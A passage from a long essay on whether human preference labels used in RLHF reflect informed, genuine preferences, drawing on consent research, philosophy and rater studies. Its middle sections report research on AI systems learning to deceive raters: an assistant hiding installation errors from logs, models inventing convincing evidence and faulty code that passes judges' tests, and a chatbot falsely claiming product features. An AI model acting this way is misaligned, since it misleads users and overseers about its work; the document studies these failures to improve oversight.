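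Patients can validly consent to an early drug trial whose side effects are still unknown. But the rater's label is a poor guide to what she would choose if she knew that a result in summary A was made up, even if nobody else has noticed it either.

### Telling and understanding

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to join a clinical trial or to enroll their child. About 76% understood that they could leave at any time, but only 53% understood the use of a placebo and 52% understood that chance would determine who got which treatment. In studies that asked whether people understood the risks, 67% did, while 55% could name a risk in studies that asked them to. None of the figures had clearly improved in 30 years, and Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The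 reality of informed consent*, still describe patients' understanding as limited.

Participants appeared to understand less about a trial's purpose when they had to explain it in their own words than when they chose an answer from a list. Guessing probably accounts for some of the difference. If half of a group understands a point and the other half guesses between two options, about 75% will answer correctly.

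Shorter documents may not help much. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, Matsui, Lie and colleagues (2012) mailed 581 people in a Japanese district either an 11-page consent form for a genetic study or a five-page version. Among those who joined the study, 35% of the people who got the long form and 31% of those who got the short one said they had read none of it. People who had read at least half remembered about as much from either version. Only 45% with the long form and 35% with the short one knew that their personal information might become public against the researchers' wishes. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correspond to what they could recall.

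A developer should ask raters to explain a guideline in their own words or apply it to a new example, not just tick a box. Tam and colleagues cite an analysis in which longer discussions and better-written forms improved understanding, but multimedia presentations did not. Talking through some examples with a new rater may therefore be worth the time.

Developers have one advantage over doctors because they can show a rater a fact on the screen beside the two answers, whereas a trial participant has to remember for months that she may be taking a placebo. Some raters will already understand the fact and won't need to see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor needn't explain a treatment to a patient who specializes in it, which suggests that disclosure matters mainly because it leads to understanding.

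### Preferences that rest on mistakes

It isn't clear whether the rater who chose summary A by mistake preferred it. In a 1977 essay, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are those her behavior reveals, including any that rest on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the right state of mind to choose. In these terms, the rater has a manifest preference for A and a true preference for B. Harsanyi thought only true preferences should count when we work out what is best for society.

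The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test for desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person's rational desires are the ones that survive when she repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. In 1986, Peter Railton treated the better-informed person as an adviser. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, not for himself, because their needs differ. Someone who knows a city perfectly doesn't need a map, but would want his less informed self to have one.

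David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could be fully informed in the way these theories require. To compare two lives, a person would have to know what living each one is like, and knowing one can make it impossible to experience the other. For example, someone who remembers great wealth can't experience a simple life as someone who has never known anything else does. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that absorbing so much information could change a person's character and concerns, which would make it unclear why the ordinary person should defer to what this altered self wants.

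These are serious objections to defining a person's good in terms of full information. They are much weaker as objections to informing raters, because the rater with the two summaries is missing one fact, and learning it won't change who she is. They matter more when raters compare advice on whether to have a child or leave a religion, because the relevant knowledge includes what it is like to live with the result.

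A developer can reasonably aim at either immediate or informed preferences, as long as it says which. Immediate enjoyment is a fair target for a chatbot that tells bedtime stories. Informed preferences are a better target when someone asks about a drug or a mortgage, because she usually cares about what will happen if she follows the advice. A label that clearly shows which summary a rater likes on reading may still be weak evidence of her informed preference. Suppose summary A contains an appealing made-up result, and it is chosen by 80% of the raters who would prefer it knowing the truth and 70% of those who wouldn't. A label for A then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, as evidence of an informed preference for A.

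A developer that aims for informed preferences can overrule any label it dislikes by claiming that the rater would have chosen differently if she had understood. The developer should tell her what she was missing and let her answer, rather than guess what she would say.

### What a rater may need to know

The facts a rater needs depend on the task, but four kinds come up often. A rater may need to know whether an answer is true, or whether a program works. If she is judging an AI agent's work, she may need to know what it did out of her sight, such as which files it deleted. If an answer offers further help, it matters whether the model can provide it. She may also need to know what the developer will do with her label.

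How the label will be used is the easiest of these to explain, and knowing it can change the rater's answer. A rater may pick a joking reply to a tax question because it amuses her. If she knows that her label will help shape replies to millions of people, some of them in trouble with the tax office, she may pick the plain reply instead. Both choices are sincere, but the first is about which reply she enjoys and the second is about which reply would suit those people.

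### Beliefs about what the model can do

A rater might compare two clips of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along the edge of a cliff and one where it takes a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car will always drive perfectly, but much worse if it sometimes swerves. The rater's choice therefore depends on how well she expects the car to drive after training, which neither clip shows.

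Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect labels. They randomly assigned people to watch a video of a simulated car driving safely, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After excluding people who failed quality checks, the researchers analyzed 46 per group. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious drives more than those who had seen the safe driving did (p = 0.015).

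The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The people who saw no video didn't differ significantly from either group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so it doesn't show how beliefs affect labels people are less sure of.

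Dandekar and colleagues also simulated raters with mistaken beliefs. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff, and sometimes moved at random. When it moved at random half the time, training on labels from raters who knew this gave it an average score of -7.36, compared with -8.45 when raters assumed it had perfect control. Accurate beliefs usually helped, but when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, raters who assumed perfect control produced the better result (3.11 against 1.47).

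For a simplified case with noiseless labels, the researchers prove a limit on the damage. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most

δ/(1 - γ)

where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much the agent's future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, an error of two points costs at most 20. Small errors in belief can therefore be expensive when an agent's actions have lasting effects.

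A chatbot rater faces the same problem when one answer offers to complete a user's tax return and the other recommends an accountant. If she last tried a chatbot two years ago, she may not know what current models can do. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a model's known limitations, or showing them examples of its latest behavior as training proceeds. The examples should be typical, because a single video of a crash can make raters more cautious without showing them how often the car crashes.

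### When the rater sees only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what happens when raters can't see everything an AI system did. In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a set of tools for running programs on Nvidia's chips. The rater sees only a log, which records any failure if the assistant installs CUDA normally. But the assistant can instead add a command that discards error messages, and then a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as installing only the driver.

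Suppose the driver is worth 1 point to the user and working CUDA is worth 10 more. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1 because the user dislikes concealment. If only the driver appears in the log, the rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there, for a value of 1, or to have hidden a failure, for a value of 1 - 5 - 1 = -5. She therefore values the result at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (-5) = -2.

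| What the assistant did | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed the driver and stopped | Driver only | 1 | -2 |
| Installed the driver, failed on CUDA, hid the error | Driver only | -5 | -2 |
| Installed the driver, failed on CUDA, reported the error | Driver and error | -4 | -4 |
| Installed both | Driver and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

The hidden failure is worse than the reported one but looks two points better to the rater. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she prefers it 88% of the time. If she could see everything, she would prefer it only 27% of the time.

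Training on the rater's labels teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though she read the whole log and drew a sensible conclusion. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5 points on average, or (11 - 2) / 2, but is actually worth 3. Reporting them appears to be worth 3.5, which is its true value.

Making raters more suspicious can encourage honest reporting, but it can also lead training to favor the wrong action. With these numbers, training favors honest reporting only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. But suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. If the rater is 90% sure that silence hides a failure, stopping looks worth -4.4 when it is actually worth 1. Trying to install CUDA and reporting the result is worth -2.5 on average, and the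 rater values it correctly, so training favors an attempt that will probably fail.

Lang and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can sometimes correct for what raters can't see if it is given their beliefs about it. In four simulated cases where ordinary training produced the wrong behavior, the corrected version produced the right behavior in three. But developers rarely know raters' beliefs that precisely. Where possible, it is simpler to keep the error messages and show them to the rater.

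### Raters and the models they train

If raters can't tell whether an answer is true, training on their approval may make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The best-known test of this, now mostly of historical interest, is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It used two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and articles and the other to write programs. People judged whether each answer was correct, with three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for being right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the judges had the relevant information in front of them but little chance to absorb it.

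| Task | Judges' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. If judges approved 80% of correct answers both before and after training, then in the first row the likelihood ratio of an approval label, as evidence that an answer is correct, would have fallen from 1.95 (0.8/0.41) to 1.23 (0.8/0.651). Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, and that the programming model's faulty code often passed the simple tests that judges wrote.

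Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passages. The model being trained saw only short extracts, and about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them. It could therefore learn to sound right while hardly being able to learn the correct answers. When the researchers supplied the missing text, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%.

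Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human judges. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original error rates are still evidence that people can get worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained, but they don't show how often this happens when developers give models and reward models the text they need. The correction strengthens the case for adequate information, because a reward model that can't check an answer against its source can reward little except how plausible the answer seems.

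Falsehoods don't necessarily become harder to spot as training continues. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that as models were trained to persuade, their fabrications became more obvious, while the models got worse at recognizing made-up claims. But models did the checking, so the test doesn't show whether human raters would have noticed the fabrications.

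### Judging after the consequences

Sometimes a rater can't know whether advice is good until someone acts on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely says that a certain model has it. The false claim raises her rating if she rates the conversation immediately, because her rating depends on what she expects to receive, but it doesn't raise her rating if she waits until the television arrives.

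The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on immediate judgments and another on judgments made after seeing simulated consequences. An AI model supplied both the judgments and the consequences. The researchers argue that the simulation can be useful without being accurate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

They then had 200 people each shop with one of the two versions, rate that version from 1 to 5, and rate it again after learning whether the item they had bought met their requirements.

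| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned items | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the second chatbot and might have chosen the first. Among people who used the first chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited.

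This method suits shopping because the quality of the advice depends mostly on whether the item meets the customer's requirements. The results of career advice may take years to appear, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight can also make good advice look bad. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells travelers that they have a 90% chance of making a connection. One in ten will miss it and may rate the advice badly. With many travelers, the average rating still reflects the true odds, but a single traveler's rating depends partly on luck. A developer could reduce this problem by showing raters how often each outcome occurs rather than just one outcome.

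### Information that persuades

A critic can object that no way of informing raters is neutral, because information also frames and persuades. A doctor can make a prognosis seem more hopeful, without saying anything false, by beginning and ending with the good news. Warning a patient about a side effect can even help cause it. A developer that tells a rater some readers found an answer condescending may lead her to find it condescending too. And a developer that mentions only the flaws of the answer it dislikes is manipulating her, even if every flaw is real.

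The objection is a good reason to be careful about which facts raters get and who selects them, but not to withhold facts altogether, because raters who lack a fact make assumptions in its place. Lang and colleagues' rater had to guess what a log that showed no errors meant, and her guess made hidden failures look better than reported ones. She would not have had to guess if she had been told what happened.

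It is also safer to tell raters that summary A contains a made-up result than that other readers disliked it, because raters could check the first claim against the study, while the second mainly hints at what to answer. When several facts matter, a developer could ask one person to choose the most important fact in favor of A and another to do the same for B, then show raters both. If a fact changes labels only when it is worded a particular way, the wording is probably responsible.

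### Revealing the fact and asking again

A developer can test directly whether a missing fact matters by revealing it and asking again. Suppose 200 raters chose summary A over summary B. The developer tells a random half of them that A contains a made-up result, tells the other half something true but irrelevant, such as the number of pages in the study, and asks everyone to choose again. Of the 100 who learned about the made-up result, 45 switch to B, compared with 12 of the other 100. People sometimes change their answers just because they are asked twice, so the developer subtracts the second rate from the first. The fact itself changed about 33% of the labels, give or take 12 percentage points.

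Except for the fact, the second group should see the same screen as the first, because what raters see can affect what they report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, researchers showed people the answer they had rejected as though they had chosen it, and people missed 91% of these swaps. Some raters may also stick with their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the fact look less important than it is. The developer can check for this by giving the fact to a new group before they choose.

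Liang and colleagues' study with shoppers works similarly. Ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight barely changed when people rated it a second time, so asking twice probably doesn't explain why ratings of the other chatbot fell by more than a point.

Some of the 55 raters who stay with A may know that the result is made up and still prefer the better-written summary, in which case their labels are now stronger evidence than before. Others may not have understood what the developer told them. The developer should ask each of these raters to explain the problem with A in their own words, which would help separate the two groups.

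Developers can also use the test to choose what to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a consent form listing every serious risk can become too long to understand. Instructions for raters can have the same problem. Developers should show raters a fact that changes a third of the labels, but they can usually leave out one that changes 1%, unless the rare cases are dangerous. The test needs only a sample of raters, so a developer can run it even when investigating every answer would cost too much.

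But a developer can reveal only what it knows. It can't run the test on the made-up result until someone has compared the summary with the study, and it can't run it on the failed installation if nobody kept the error messages.

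## Whether there was a preference to report

A rater can be free, capable and well informed and still have no preference between two answers. In the 1970s, psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to judge four identical pairs of stockings. According to *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and many described differences in quality that didn't exist.

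Chatbot answers usually do differ, but nobody has a preference between two of them before reading them. A rater starts with more general preferences, such as a liking for short explanations or a dislike of flattery. So the fourth condition requires her judgment to come from something that would lead her to the same judgment on another day, or in reply to an equivalent question, and not just from the way this question was worded. It can't require her to have ranked the two answers in advance.

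### Survey answers that change like coin flips

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) examined a survey in which the same Americans were asked the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

Some people had presumably changed their minds. But on one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the longer gap should have produced more changes. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and everyone else answered as if flipping a coin. He later called the coin-flippers' answers "non-attitudes". If a share s of people never change and the rest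 choose at random, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 - s)/2

For 13 in 20, or 65%, s is 30%.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a reply based on the same survey, rejects the conclusion that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It argues that someone can hold an attitude and still answer differently from one interview to the next. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most of the instability in answers came from vague questions rather than from respondents' vague attitudes.

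Asking about an invented topic gives cleaner evidence, because no one can already have a view of it. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion, and far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Their answers may still have reflected something more general, such as trust in government.

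### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

Non-attitudes are unstable, but even a stable answer can depend on how someone asks for it. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Each student saw pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a lower chance of a bigger prize. He chose the bet he would rather play, and later priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students set a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize every time they had chosen the other bet in the pair.

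An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives one student's answers in full. The average payoffs follow from the odds.

| | Long shot | Safe bet |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 400 points (35 chances in 36) |
| Lose | 150 points (25 in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) |
| Average payoff | 385 points | 386 points |
| Times chosen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| His bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

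The student favored one bet when choosing and the other when bidding, but he told Lichtenstein that he was satisfied with his choices and his bids. A developer who repeated either question would have found his answers reliable despite this conflict.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to how people price bets. A bidder starts from the amount he could win and lowers it to account for the odds and the possible loss. Choosing between bets has no such starting point, so a large prize raises a bet's price more than it raises the chance that he chooses the bet.

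AI developers also use different methods. Some have raters compare answers, while others have them score answers one at a time. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people who had rated chatbots for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four models at once, scored every conversation from 0 to 100, and ranked the four models. The top score and the top rank went to the same model 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.57. Ignoring ties, this means the scores and rankings put about 79% of pairs of models in the same order.

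The mismatches were common, but much of the disagreement in PRISM-X looks like random variation in people's judgments of similar models. On average, the four models came out in the same order whether people scored them, ranked them or said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The students' reversals were different because pricing consistently favored one kind of bet.

### Prices from a Social Security number

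People can also be consistent about values that began with an arbitrary number. In an experiment reported in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, then gave the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

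Nearly all the students also offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The first number, or anchor, shifted all their prices, but the differences between those prices remained sensible. The researchers called this combination "coherent arbitrariness".

In later experiments, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found in 2012 that random anchors hardly changed what people would pay for ordinary goods. The size of the original effect is therefore a poor guide to how much anchors matter elsewhere.

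Anchoring would do more harm to scores than to comparisons. A rater who scores a mediocre first answer 40 may score two better ones 50 and 60. If she had started at 70, she might have given them 80 and 90. The ranking is the same in both cases, but a developer who trains on the raw numbers would think she was much happier with the answers in the second. Her later scores would also be consistent with her earlier ones, so comparing them wouldn't reveal that the starting point was arbitrary.

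### Constructed or discovered

Slovic argued in his 1995 paper *The Construction of Preference* that people's "preferences are often constructed in the process of elicitation", which means while someone is asking about them. Standard theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking will put the options in the same order, a principle called procedure invariance. If choosing and pricing give opposite orders, no single underlying ranking can explain both.

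Because Slovic wrote "often," his claim allows that people sometimes have settled preferences. A rater who dislikes being lied to, for example, needn't invent that dislike when she reads a false answer.

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them and learn how to act on them. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question may be impulsive, but their answers become more consistent with experience. Plott knew the opposing evidence well, because he and David Grether had repeated the experiment on bets with real money in 1979 and the reversals persisted.

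Repetition sometimes makes people's choices more consistent, as Plott predicted. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals became much rarer after people had priced the bets several times in an auction. But Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people's bids in repeated markets drifted toward earlier market prices. People may therefore become consistent because they anchor on the same prices, not because they have discovered what they wanted all along.

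Experience alone isn't enough either. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Plott could reply that gamblers get plenty of practice choosing bets but very little pricing them.

Raters have a similar problem. A rater who compares a thousand condolence messages gets practice but never learns how any of them felt to a grieving person. Any feedback she gets is usually about whether she matched her employer's answer, which teaches her the employer's preferences. Users sometimes get better feedback. A man who cooks from a chatbot's recipes every week learns whether he likes long instructions, and the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study revised their ratings once they knew whether they had bought the right item. When people can experience the consequences of their judgments, Plott's view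 gives developers a reason to wait until they have.

### Four sources of an unstable answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort unstable ratings into categories that call for different remedies. With slight changes, they are as follows.

| What lies behind the answer | Example | If the developer asks again | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A rater sees no difference that matters between two stock greetings, but the form makes her pick one | The match is close to chance, unless a habit such as picking the left answer decides it | None |
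| Constructed preference | A rater favors a frank answer when the form asks which is better, and a cautious one when it asks which is worse | She repeats her answer if the wording stays the same, and may reverse it if the wording changes | Some, mainly about what she favors under that wording |
| Weak but real preference | A rater slightly prefers the shorter of two poems and picks it three times in four | She usually picks the same poem, but often doesn't | Some, and it adds up over repeated labels |
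| Measurement artifact | A rater doesn't notice that an answer only repeats her question | She changes her score once she reads it properly | None until the developer fixes the task |

A judgment that a rater forms on the spot can still be good evidence of a user's judgment if the two start from similar tastes and see the answer in similar conditions. A user who reads an answer for the first time also has to decide on the spot whether she likes it.

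The wording or layout of a form can produce most of an apparent preference. Suppose raters favor the frank answer 80% of the time when the form asks which answer is better, but only 40% of the time when it asks which is worse. A developer who uses only the first form will fit a reward gap of ln 4, or 1.39. Averaged over both forms, raters favor the frank answer 60% of the time, which gives a gap of only 0.41.

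### How much a weak preference is worth

Statisticians have a good explanation of how inconsistent labels can still be meaningful. In random-utility theory, how much a person likes an option varies from moment to moment around an average, and she picks whichever option seems better at the time. The Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF is one such model, so RLHF already allows for raters who change their minds.

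On this view, a rater who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. If a rater who preferred B would pick B just as often, each label has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning a rater is three times as likely to pick an answer if she prefers it as if she prefers the other. The majority of three independent labels would match her preference 84% of the time. Yet if asked twice, she would give the same label only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), making her even less consistent than Converse's respondents.

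The calculation gives another way to read Converse's result. Suppose 65% of people take the same side twice. It may be that 30% have firm opinions and the rest flip coins, or that everyone has a weak preference and follows it 77% of the time. Asking a third time doesn't distinguish these accounts, because both predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer all three times. After ten rounds, the first account predicts 30% and the second 8%, but few people would answer ten times without remembering their earlier answers.

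Confusing the two accounts does little harm if people without a view choose at random, because their errors tend to cancel out. But the stocking experiment suggests that they may instead share a habit that can determine which answer wins.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how stable people's comparisons of chatbot answers are. The questions came from their own ChatGPT histories, and some answers drew on personal facts about them. Ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

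| First judgment | Favored the same answer three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

People who felt more strongly were more consistent, as random-utility theory predicts. The researchers excluded slight preferences when they tested their models because only 58.6% of the repeats matched. This may have discarded useful evidence. People could answer "about the same", and did so in 18% of the judgments the researchers kept. Someone who answered at random with that share of ties would favor the same side again only 41% of the time, so 58.6% could reflect a weak preference. With only 29 comparisons, though, the true rate could plausibly range from about 41% to 74%.

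Averages over many people are much steadier than one person's labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and used each half to estimate which placements people preferred. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the answers labeled the advertisements and 0.966 when they didn't.

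A shared bias can also produce a stable average. *LLMAdBench* randomized the order of the answers, so a habit of picking one side can't explain its average, but a bias toward some other feature still could.

People can also judge AI answers very consistently when the question is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, compared with about 52% expected if ratings were spread evenly at random. But annotators could check similarity in the text, whereas deciding which answer is better also requires weighing one quality against another.

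### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, where people rated the answers in their own conversations with chatbots, and PluriHarms, where people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They used software to find similar items that the same person had rated, and applied a 15-point cutoff for inconsistency to both datasets.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
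|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median share of a rater's own pairs that were inconsistent | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PluriHarms rate is too high as a measure of instability. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which up to 100 people rated. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of these pairs equivalent, but thought people should give the two prompts in each of the other four pairs different scores. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about pupils. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored one prompt over 15 points higher than its partner, and it was the one the researchers thought more harmful.

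The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Scores within these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases, or 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. These differences are fairly good evidence that wording affects judgments of harm. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the second reactor prompt mentioned maximizing power output, which some raters may have read as a legitimate engineering goal.

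The PRISM rate has a similar problem. All but one of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different answers, which was their task.

In an appendix check at the same similarity cutoff, the rate is much higher, with 54.9% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and most began with four answers on one screen. Four answers make six pairs, which gives about 48,000 pairs, so this larger set may consist mostly of rival answers to the same prompt. If so, the 54.9% mainly reflects that people liked some answers better than others.

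Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same, and classified these by hand.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A stock greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
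| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The 57% figure comes from cases the researchers selected because the scores differed, so it doesn't estimate the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. They acknowledge that the sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

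The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' sense of what people can care about. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They treat the close link between content and category as support for their scheme, but it is weak support because they used the content to assign the categories.

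Inconsistent scores in PRISM could also come from the way it collected ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an opening screen with answers from up to four models. The rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no numbers shown. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, and each later screen showed two answers from that model. A rater with perfectly stable tastes might therefore score the same plain greeting higher beside three clumsy ones than beside three warm ones.

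Some of the repeats may come from a single screen, where the rater saw two copies of the same reply. In one of the 44 cases, a rater thanked the model for its "very helpful advice" and scored its reply, which mentioned tips on investing, at both 100 and 50. She is unlikely to have had exactly the same exchange in two conversations, but a model that writes two short replies to one message can easily produce the same text twice.

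Several of the published examples, including this one and the "Hello" example, contain a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some raters may have scored one copy and left the other at 50. These cases would then be measurement artifacts and would not show whether the rater had a preference.

The three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids these problems because people compared the same two answers on different days. It had only ten participants, but it is better evidence of how often a rater's choice changes than the 44 cases are. People repeated about two thirds of their choices, which fits a mixture of clear preferences, weak preferences and some choices made without any preference.

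### People who defend choices they didn't make

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Experiments on it suggest that raters' explanations are a poor test of whether their preferences are real.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Some praised details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

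Wenbin Wu adapted the experiment to chatbot answers in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page showed participants one answer, told them it was the one they had chosen as better, and asked why. For four of those ten choices, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

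One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

Wu used AI models to trace what each explanation referred to, then checked the results by hand.

| Explanation after a swap | Cases |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 (9%) |
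| Fitted the answer the person had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Fitted the swapped answer | 42 (21%) |
| Too vague to tell | 71 (35.5%) |

The experiment doesn't show that the participants had no preferences. They chose with both answers in view, before the page showed the wrong one, so the swap couldn't have affected their choices. They may not have objected because they had forgotten the text, trusted the website, or didn't want to make a fuss. In the later questionnaire, nine people described the swaps although they had not objected to any of them at the time.

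The explanations provide some evidence of real preferences. Among the 111 undetected cases that Wu could trace, 62% of the explanations fitted the original choice, even though the participant was looking at the other answer. If people had made up reasons from the text in front of them, hardly any should have fitted the original. To find out how stable the choices were, Wu would have needed to show both answers again and ask for a new choice, which he lists as future work.

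The experiment does discredit one way of checking labels: showing a rater her recorded choice and asking whether she stands by it. If all raters confirm a correct record and 91% confirm a wrong one, the likelihood ratio of a confirmation is 1/0.91, or about 1.1, so a confirmation is almost no evidence that the record is right.

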